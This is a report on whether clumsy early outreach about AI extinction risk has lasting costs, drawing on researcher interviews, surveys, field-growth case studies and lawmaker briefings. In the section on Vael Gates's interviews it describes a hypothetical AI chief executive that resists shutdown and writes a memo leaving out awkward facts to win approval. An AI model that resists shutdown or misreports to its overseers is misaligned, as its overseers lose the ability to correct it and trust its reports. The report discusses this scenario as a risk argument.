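# Poisoning the well: whether clumsy early outreach about AI risk does lasting harm

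## The argument for caution and its historical precedents

In debates about AI risk, "poisoning the well" means giving an audience a bad first argument that makes it dismissive of better ones later. The arguments usually concern existential risk, the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The audiences that matter most are machine learning researchers, who build the systems, and policymakers, who could restrain them. People who want both groups to take the risk seriously disagree about how to do outreach. Some would go slowly, prepare the case well and leave it to respected messengers. Others answer that time is short, that most listeners have heard nothing about the risk, and that plain speech works better than hedging.

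An early quarrel of this kind began in 2011, when Alexander Kruel, who posted on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, started emailing academics to ask what they thought about AI risk. *Interview series on risks from AI* preserves his template. Kruel explained that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic post, and he asked for permission to publish the answers. He then asked by what year AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming; how likely such a system was to modify itself up to vastly superhuman abilities within hours, days or five years; and how likely human extinction was within a century as a result. He restated the last question in the notation of conditional probability. Recipients who wanted to know why anyone would ask these questions had to write back for reading material.

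Some of Kruel's fellow posters were appalled by his campaign. In the thread *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, a commenter called WrongBot thought it was "almost certainly doing more harm than good". WrongBot argued that the questionnaires introduced the community's ideas badly, giving researchers a poor first impression of everyone in it and lowering the odds that they would ever help. Kruel replied that he had asked for feedback before writing to anyone and had never claimed to represent the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation working on the subject. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the interviews among useful jobs for volunteers. Kruel added that nobody could put these questions to a lot of researchers without sounding a bit wacky.

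*Kruel AI Interviews*, by AI Impacts, counts 37 experts who answered Kruel, most of whom seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible. A reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, a post of some of the answers, suspected that clearer emails would have drawn fewer replies to the effect that *Terminator* is fiction. But the interviews don't show whether the emails did lasting harm. A professor who found extinction implausible may well have thought so before the email arrived, and the professors most put off by it would not have answered.

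In logic, "poisoning the well" means deliberately discrediting an opposing speaker in advance, as when a lawyer tells the jury that the next witness lies for money. In this report, it means the damage a supporter does by accident when making a bad argument. Michael Aird's *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* uses the phrase this way, as another name for making a bad first impression in some communities. (Field-building is work to increase the number, skill and standing of the people working on a problem.) Aird lists it separately from making an issue partisan, which is a useful distinction because even an excellent pitch can make an issue partisan.

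### How one pitch could do lasting harm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the argument for caution in a comment on LessWrong. He imagines someone who walks up to a researcher working to make AI more capable and blames them for hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the visitor to go away, and now has an answer ready for everyone who comes later, however good their case: "Oh, pfft, I've already heard the argument for that, it's stupid". Psychologists use the term inoculation for the resistance people gain by meeting and rejecting a weak version of an argument. Byrnes recommends treating such researchers as future allies and winning them over with patient teaching.

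His example combines an insult with a weak argument, and the insult may account for most of the effect. Kruel's emails, by contrast, were polite. Still, tone is clearly part of the worry. Marius Hobbhahn reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* that most people really dislike alarmist attitudes.

People do change their minds, so the argument for caution has to explain why a bad first impression of AI risk would last. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, gives the fullest explanation. It first argues that most people who hear of a new project will only ever give it a tiny amount of thought, which makes their first impression hard to change. For example, a professor who spends four minutes on AI risk and finds it silly has no reason to return to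 it.

Four minutes is also too short to assess the argument itself, so the listener judges the person making it instead. 80,000 Hours calls the areas where this and similar dangers are greatest "fragile fields". Such fields have no settled reputation and poor feedback on whether anything is working, and because they lack an expert consensus, people judge them by whoever happens to be involved. Global health is comparatively safe because it is enormous, everyone accepts it as legitimate, and its successes are often measurable. Policy and strategy for transformative AI, by contrast, "might be the very riskiest" area the organisation recommends. Even dull work can do harm there, because any given paper in a small field may be somebody's introduction to the subject, and people tend to rate a field by its typical example more than by its best one.

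80,000 Hours has real evidence from its own history that a first message can outlive its retraction. In its early days it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, and donating much of the salary. The staff weren't confident that this was the best advice, but it brought easy publicity. Years later, after several statements to the contrary, many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation. This is weaker evidence for a poisoned well, because those people are still listening even though they misremember the advice.

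Early descriptions of a subject last partly because journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote, and names are very hard to change once in use. Whoever speaks first therefore has some influence on how everyone else discusses the subject. That is usually a reason for care, but it can equally be a reason to hurry, since someone careless may speak first if careful people wait.

The harm described so far is limited to the listener, but the argument becomes much more worrying if a bad impression spreads. 80,000 Hours imagines an enthusiast who pitches a half-formed idea to all the likely millionaires and comes across as naive. The donors decline, and are then less likely to meet anyone with a similar proposal. Promising graduate students may similarly avoid a field with a lacklustre reputation. In AI, the experts an official would consult are largely the people who build the systems, so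 researchers' contempt for an argument can also influence what ministers are told. The one large real case of spillover that 80,000 Hours gives is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder said he was practising effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. The collapse damaged every cause he had claimed to support. But the authorities charged him with fraud, so the case does not show whether a clumsy email would also damage a reputation.

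If the harm does fall on everyone, outreach also faces what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose some outreach would do harm, ten people could each carry it out, and each has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging it as a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, even though nine in ten judge correctly on average. Bostrom's remedy is for each person to give weight to the others' judgement and hold back when most of them would object. Requiring unanimity would go too far the other way, since the most pessimistic person could then veto any good project.

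80,000 Hours does not conclude that people should keep quiet. It considers perfectionism a mistake too, and it expects cautious people, who need its warning least, to take it most to heart. For doubtful cases, it suggests sharing the work privately with a specific group first. Caution doesn't require concealment either. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC* argues that people in Washington can say what they really think, cooperatively, without poisoning the well.

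### Precedents

80,000 Hours offers the historical example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients' lives by cleaning their hands. His colleagues indulged him at first, and infections on his unit plummeted. But after miscommunications and hospital politics, they came to regard him as a crank, demoted him and gave up the practice, and patients went on dying of infection for decades. 80,000 Hours blames the delay on poor communication and poor relations with colleagues. That may be right, but physicians of the time also had no germ theory to explain why washing should help, and a more tactful Semmelweis might have met much of the same resistance.

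A closer parallel comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended Kruel's interviews and by 2017 worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In its report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, he examined how young fields grow or fail to. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the AI risk field as of mid-2016. Two of the fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had done badly. Cryonics preserves people at low temperature once medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. By Muehlhauser's count, only about 250 people had undergone it since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build almost anything with tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms together precisely. Its founder, Eric Drexler, had promoted it since the mid-1980s, but when the United States set up a national nanotechnology programme, the organisers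 largely left him out and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser saw the same sequence in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates went to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of coverage. This irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, cryobiologists and chemists respectively, who saw an idea without compelling support get more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the coverage had brought in a lot of money. Meanwhile, the advocates spoke dismissively of those fields, even though they were the obvious sources of recruits and grants, and the scientists responded by excluding them.

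*Cold War* (Mike Darwin, 1991) gives a detailed but partisan account of how cryobiologists shut out cryonics. Darwin is a cryonicist and warns readers that he is one of the "generals" in the fight. By his account, the cryobiologists were not hostile at first. Their opinions were divided when Robert Ettinger, whose book launched the movement, sent them his manuscript around 1963. In July 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave practical advice over the telephone on how to freeze a patient, and that December he wrote to wish Ettinger continued success. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics and often said that one might as well try to turn hamburger back into a cow.

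Darwin attributes this change to pressure among colleagues. By early 1970 members of the Society for Cryobiology had approached every cryobiologist on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory board and pushed them to resign. One of them, Armand Karow, had accepted cryonics money for research on freezing rat hearts. He believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the society's journal because of the connection, and he told Darwin that he had learned his lesson. In 1982 the society adopted a bylaw that let its governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in anticipation of reanimating them. The bylaw remained in force until December 2017.

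The verdict lasted thirty-five years, and in Karow's experience it spread to colleagues and editors, as the argument for caution predicts. The case fits the rest of the argument less well. The cryobiologists' first impression was mixed and in places friendly, and the hostility grew over years of publicity and association. Semmelweis's colleagues also went along with him at first. Both outcomes depended more on how advocates and their neighbours behaved over time than on a botched introduction. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Muehlhauser took his list of the cryobiologists' reprisals from a cryonicist's history. The incidents on it match those in Darwin's account, so the two are probably not independent.

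Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the advocates' conduct had made a difference. He wrote that the questionable feasibility of revival and of assemblers might entirely explain the slow growth. If nobody can revive a frozen body, the cryobiologists who turned away were right, and a better pitch should not have won them over. Evidence that bad outreach holds back good ideas has to come from an idea that was good, so Semmelweis is the more useful precedent, despite the problems with his case.

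The same study also describes fields that offended many people and still flourished. Muehlhauser quotes the legal scholar Douglas Baird on the early days of law and economics. Baird recalled that Richard Posner would spend six weeks on family law and then publish articles explaining that everyone in the field was completely wrong, and that they would reply, "No, we were only 80 percent wrong". By the 1980s the approach was becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship. Bioethicists, many of them theologians and philosophers, annoyed many doctors but ended up teaching them. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. However, Posner had finished articles to present, and the bioethicists took up questions that the medical profession had neglected. Compared with these fields, cryonics seems to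 have suffered more from publicity with too little work behind it than from rudeness.

Transformer's recent *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that AI safety also did things in the wrong order, with a technical community sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action. Unlike the cryonicists, who had the public's attention without the science, the AI safety community on this account lacked public support, which is hard to build by talking to fewer outsiders.

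### Speaking now or waiting

Even if the worry about how people react is right, whether to hold back depends on how many listeners a rough pitch would make unreceptive and whether a better one will reach them in time. A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows this tradeoff.

- p is the share of listeners whom a rough pitch persuades now.
- d is the share of the remaining listeners whom it closes to any later pitch.
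- r is the share of open-minded listeners whom a better pitch would persuade.
- u is the chance that the better pitch comes in time to matter.

Speaking now wins over p at once. Of the other 1 − p, a share 1 − d stays open, and the better pitch later persuades r of those with probability u. Waiting leaves everyone open but wins nobody until the better pitch comes. The expected shares persuaded are therefore:

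- speaking now: p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ru
- waiting: ru

Rearranging, waiting does better only if

d > p(1 − ru) / (ru(1 − p))

Suppose the rough pitch persuades one listener in ten (p = 0.1) and the better pitch would persuade three in ten (r = 0.3). If the better pitch has a 90 percent chance of coming in time (u = 0.9), the threshold is 0.30, so silence is wiser only if the rough pitch permanently alienates more than 30 percent of the people it fails to persuade. If that chance is only 30 percent (u = 0.3), the threshold rises to 1.12. No share can exceed 1, so speaking now is better even if every unpersuaded listener refuses ever to listen again. The same is true whenever the better pitch, discounted for the chance that it comes too late, would persuade fewer people than the rough one does today (ru < p).

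Much of the dispute about caution is about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Two people can agree completely about how audiences behave and still give opposite advice because one expects dangerous AI in three years and the other in thirty.

The model leaves out spread to colleagues, the part of the argument that frightens people most. If we add a crude version of it, in which each listener whom the rough pitch closes off also closes off one colleague who never heard it, both thresholds halve, to 0.15 and 0.56, and waiting can be the better choice even when time is short. The thresholds go back up if the people who were convinced also tell their colleagues what convinced them. The model also assumes that while one advocate waits, nobody else makes a clumsy pitch to the same audience. The unilateralist's curse gives a reason to doubt that, because when many people are free to send a clumsy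 email, somebody probably will.

A more general reply is that such harms are easy to imagine but seldom large enough to change a decision. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argued this in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread, when asked how his own research might turn out to have been bad for the world. He thinks that for people making a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually a far bigger consideration than the chance that it does net harm. Changing the world a lot takes a lot of effort, and he is sceptical that people often do it by accident. He objected to people being paralysed by "kind of tentative arguments" about side effects. Christiano was not discussing outreach specifically, but his point also applies to Kruel's emails. Even if all 37 interviews had been respectful,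 they would hardly have moved the field forward, so it is odd to expect that their awkwardness set it back by years.

The cautious side can reply that it is easier to put someone off an idea than to win them over. Christiano accepts a similar asymmetry in biosecurity, where he thinks it is easier to make things worse than better. In the same thread, Daniel Filan challenged him on AI, arguing that trying to build intelligent machines was itself a well-meant project with a serious chance of ending very badly, so an occasional nudge to consider the downside seemed fair. Christiano also made an exception for attempts to gain political power or influence, where he thought the balance of good and harm was typically different. Meeting a lawmaker to seek their vote is closer to that exception than emailing a professor is.

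## How machine learning researchers responded to early pitches

There is no record of what the recipients of Kruel's emails thought months later. Vael Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, describes a larger set of conversations that included a follow-up. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them from the previous year's submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with an average age of about 31, and 38 were doctoral students.

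Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that nobody knows how to turn all of that into mathematics a system can optimise. The second was that such a system will have an incentive to prevent anyone from shutting it off, because it cannot reach its goals once it is off. For example, if the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, it might write a memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

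The researchers were fairly evenly split. Fifty-five of the 97 accepted the first argument and 40 did not; 55 accepted the second and 36 did not. The rest gave no usable answer. The acceptance counts are generous because Gates and a co-analyst, Maheen Shermohammed, counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it. At least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse.

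At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates asked only for a yes or no, not which way their beliefs had moved, so the 42 could include researchers who came away convinced that AI risk was nonsense.

Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else. Gates and Shermohammed took this to mean that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting, but it could also mean that the discussion hardened them.

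Other details favour the view that the interviews did little harm. People don't usually answer emails from someone who has annoyed them, although these interviewees had another reason to reply, because Gates was also asking for permission to publish the transcripts. About nine of the 12 people who did something new at work had accepted the first argument. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds, so there is least information about the people the interview was most likely to have put off.

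### Had earlier pitches already put people off?

About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety before Gates spoke to them. Gates found that these people were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic than the rest. If earlier pitches had poisoned the well, they should have been harder to convince. Among those Gates asked about working on alignment, 37 percent of the people who had heard of AI safety were interested or already doing it, compared with 10 percent of those who hadn't.

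Self-selection weakens interview evidence that researchers who had already heard of AI risk were more sympathetic to the arguments. People read about what interests them, so these researchers may have been sympathetic before they heard of the subject. Those who hated an earlier pitch could also have declined the interview. Suppose 45 of 100 researchers who have heard nothing would accept the arguments. Another 100 have heard a clumsy pitch, which leaves only 40 sympathetic and makes 30 so hostile that they ignore all invitations. An interviewer would meet the remaining 70, find 57 percent of them sympathetic, compared with 45 percent of the first group, and conclude that the pitch had helped.

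Research area may also explain part of the pattern. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and among the most likely to reject the arguments, while researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, were more likely to have heard of it and less likely to reject the arguments. So Gates's finding is evidence against the idea that early outreach badly poisoned the field, but it could easily miss a minority who had stopped listening.

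One advocate, who mostly talks to engineers, recalls a reaction very close to the one Byrnes imagined. The advocate starts with the failures of systems already in use and mentions catastrophe only at the end. The advocate remembers almost no pushback, except when leading with long-term concerns or when listeners already knew the arguments. Some of those already familiar with the arguments dismissed the whole subject as "fear-mongering from nerds who read too much science fiction", and the advocate saw little point in continuing. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common the reaction is.

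### What researchers liked to read

Gates and a colleague also ran a small pilot in which 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at major machine learning conferences, read or watched introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was rated highest overall, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's introduction was rated lower and Joseph Carlsmith's lowest, though both were popular among effective altruists.

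The researchers' preferences were fairly consistent. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. This suggests that advocates had been choosing introductions that appealed to themselves rather than to researchers.

But the researchers who liked an introduction weren't necessarily persuaded by it. Several readers of the results objected that Steinhardt's series barely mentions existential risk, which comes up mostly in part of the last of its four posts. One of them guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real subfield. If so, the researchers' problem was with the claim itself, and better delivery would not have helped much. Gates's talk is evidence against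 this view, because it was entirely about alignment and existential risk and still did well. However, participants may have rated it generously because they knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet.

Another reader suspected that status drove the ratings, since the same argument can seem deep from a respected colleague and "speculative" from a stranger. The reader proposed showing people the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered but didn't expect to have the money or the access to researchers to run such a test, and noted that the talk had done well even though Gates was not an AI researcher.

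A more hopeful suggestion was that an uncontroversial introduction might get researchers thinking and make them more receptive to the full argument months later. Inoculation theory predicts the opposite, that hearing a weakened argument makes people resistant to the full one. A single round of ratings cannot show which effect occurs.

### Seniority and standing

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, mostly other doctoral students. These included short chats, invited talks, and discussions beside a poster that took about an hour to make. He found people more open than he had expected. Even when the idea struck them as science fiction, they usually let him explain it, and a "half-decent" pitch was enough to make them curious. His experience is evidence against the idea that a pitch does damage unless it is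 excellent.

Besides avoiding alarm, he recommended starting with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a model, and connecting it to the listener's own research. Academics took papers seriously but tended to ignore blog posts. He also stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers were worried, which made him more willing to hear criticism. Even so, people who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on. They needed publications and knew that many of their colleagues did not consider AI safety a serious field.

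Hobbhahn still thought such conversations were worthwhile, because someone who had taken him seriously would be less likely to think the next advocate was crazy. If he is right, good first impressions carry over to later advocates, as bad ones do.

In his experience, postdocs and professors dismissed the problem fastest. He offered several explanations: their standing depended on their existing field, he was much more junior, and they had seen earlier AI hype collapse. Gates's data seem to conflict with this. Researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. They also tended to be at higher-ranked universities, with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match.

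The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Gates's sample included only three full professors, so a high h-index in it often meant a successful young researcher. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors and warned against reading much into their reactions. Gates also tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some will have looked strong by chance. It's plausible that able young researchers were receptive while established professors did not want to hear about existential risk from a student.

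### Did the field as a whole sour?

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times. In 2016, about half of them thought society should prioritize AI safety research more. The share was about 70 percent in the summer of 2022 and about the same in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. In all three surveys, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Clumsy outreach may have done some harm by then, but it had not turned researchers in general against safety work.

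The level of concern that surveys find depends a lot on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea. A University College London team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main worry for most of them, the team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else. Leading questions also don't explain the rise since 2016 well, because AI Impacts asked about safety research in much the same way each time.

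A more serious problem is that the surveys reached different people. The field grew enormously between 2016 and 2023, and many of the later respondents were too new to have heard any early pitch. A few hundred older researchers could have stayed dismissive without affecting the totals much.

The 2023 survey is still useful because it followed the most prominent warning researchers had ever made. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) counts hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders among the signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The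 statement was blunt and offered no technical argument. Five months later, researchers' support for safety work was no lower than before. But the signatories had the standing that Kruel lacked, so this result is little evidence of how researchers would respond to a blunt warning from an outsider.

### Outreach or AI progress

AI was improving rapidly throughout this period, so it is hard to tell whether outreach helped or hurt. Hobbhahn found his conversations much easier than three years earlier and thought one reason was that people could now picture the danger. But he had also become more senior, and his pitch may have improved. Gates's follow-up has a similar weakness because it had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed.

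Progress in AI does not automatically make researchers more concerned about it, though. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than they had estimated in 2022, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked at whether unfamiliarity explains this kind of unconcern. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 experts responded, two thirds of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought those risks were generally overstated, so a good number must have believed both. Only 21 percent had at least a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the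 technical term for the idea behind Gates's second argument. People who knew less about it were more likely to call the risks overstated, although the correlation was modest (0.23).

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That would be encouraging for outreach, since people who have heard little can still get a good first impression. But about 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terminology and worry about the risks, and they may account for some of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Familiarity with the much better-known "alignment problem" had almost no relation to people's views, so hearing the general idea seems neither to have won researchers over nor to have put them off.

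Field also ran the closest thing to a direct test of how a bad pitch affects experts. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: a sober excerpt by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid and emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but beliefs hardly changed after any of the readings, and the slight shift was towards more concern. Only 87 people finished, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and he did not check whether opinions changed later. Still, if one alarming text commonly made experts less receptive, even a group this small should have shown some sign of it.

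By 2026, many of the people warning about AI were also building it. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures had backed a warning from Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

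Outreach probably deserves only part of the credit for researchers' rising concern. People who watch a system take over more of their own work each month don't need outreach to make them think about where that leads. The rise in concern shows that any damage from early outreach was reversible for a large part of the field, but not that the outreach was harmless, because AI progress could have outweighed the damage. The harm would then have been delay, which matters a great deal if safety research was most needed in the lost years.

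Some evidence from universities suggests such a delay. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But AI safety has since recovered in a way cryonics never did. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

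Old impressions are only part of the reason academics and safety researchers remain divided. In interviews with 25 researchers, published in early 2026, academics were more sceptical than people at frontier companies about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Many safety researchers have also chosen to work outside universities and skip peer review, which they consider too slow. They often publish on LessWrong instead, where, according to Krueger, some of the confident claims convince established academics that the community doesn't know how little it knows. Professors who come across these posts get their first impression of AI safety from writing intended for the author's friends.

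## Whether plain warnings to policymakers have backfired

Most politicians had no existing views about AI, unlike most of the researchers who dismissed AI risk, and people who favour plain warnings base much of their case on that. The head of a French think tank, after two years of meetings with European and international officials, says that most of the people who organise AI summits, or who work at the United Nations, the OECD or the European Commission, have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is right, earlier arguments can't have put these officials off. The think tank also found that only about ten of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance described the danger in existential terms.

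ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), acts on the same diagnosis. The person who devised its strategy says that lawmakers mostly lack information, and that persuading them is the easiest step because they already want everyone to stay alive. Policy specialists had warned the group that extinction was outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without seeming absurd, and some recommended sticking to "current issues". ControlAI thinks they were wrong, and that advice like theirs delayed the warning by ten years.

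Officials also hear from other people while advocates prepare. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted the meetings British ministers held about AI between late 2024 and late 2025. At the technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

Nate Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will pick up on this and treat the belief as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that the bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

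By courage, Soares means naming what you think is the main problem, not being rude, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. One commenter still thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious in front of people who don't share it, because they may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots. Another warned that many people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that this pitch does a lot of damage, so he differs from the cautious side mainly about which pitches are harmful.

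### What happened in the meetings

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Wasil first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought such meetings were important but were unsure about them, and several were in favour. One fairly prominent person explicitly asked Wasil not to go, so the trip would not have happened if everyone had needed to agree.

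Most of the congressional staff Wasil met had no firm opinion and were grateful for someone who would answer basic questions, though Wasil had half expected them to laugh at extinction as science fiction. About four, one Republican and three Democrats, became strong allies in useful positions. But congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, and Wasil notes that none of them would have admitted to a worse impression of AI safety afterwards. The meetings were also not a full test of bluntness, because Wasil usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list, and would now give it more emphasis. The clearest bad feeling was among people who worked on AI safety, among whom rumours spread that Wasil had acted unilaterally.

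ControlAI's briefings were blunter. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) covers the first of them, held with British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three agreed to support a public statement that cites expert warnings of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and had 112 supporters. By 5 May it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters, according to lgonza. Both lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Some supporters signed without a meeting. About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI signed.

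The group has since expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices.

A critic on LessWrong counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The others sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That February, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of chatbots, so it may not be hard to find a few dozen who will sign something critical of AI. The critic also looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

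These are good reasons to doubt that the briefings have changed policy, but weaker evidence of a backlash. The specialists had predicted that lawmakers would not tolerate hearing about extinction, but a good number signed after hearing about it.

The counts don't show how the half who didn't sign felt. A lawmaker who declines to sign after a 45-minute briefing may be busy, unconvinced or permanently put off, and those who found the subject ridiculous probably never accepted the meeting. But lawmakers talk to each other, so if the early briefings had spoiled the subject, later ones should have gone worse. One third of the first 70 is about 23 signatures, and 48.5 percent of 160 is about 78. The later 90 meetings would then account for about 55 signatures, or roughly 60 percent, so the success rate seems to have gone up. This comparison is crude, because the two figures may have been counted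 differently, some early contacts may have signed late, and the briefers later had more practice and more worrying news to point to.

ControlAI's method also borrows from the cautious side. leticiagarcia found that when an unknown adviser asserts that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks for proof. The briefers therefore start with the 2023 extinction statement and let the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Their success is evidence that a plain message works when well-known people have endorsed it.

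Soares cites the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as further evidence that people are ready for blunt warnings. He thinks they approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote, none of them would endorse it publicly, apparently because they still thought being associated with it would hurt them politically.

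### SB 1047 and the cost of hiding the reason

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Soares summarizes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved this advice dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

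Soares drew the opposite lesson. He points to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thinks nobody had told politicians like these that the bill was about extinction, so they saw an industry trying to capture its regulator. He adds that the modest request looked "fishy", because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

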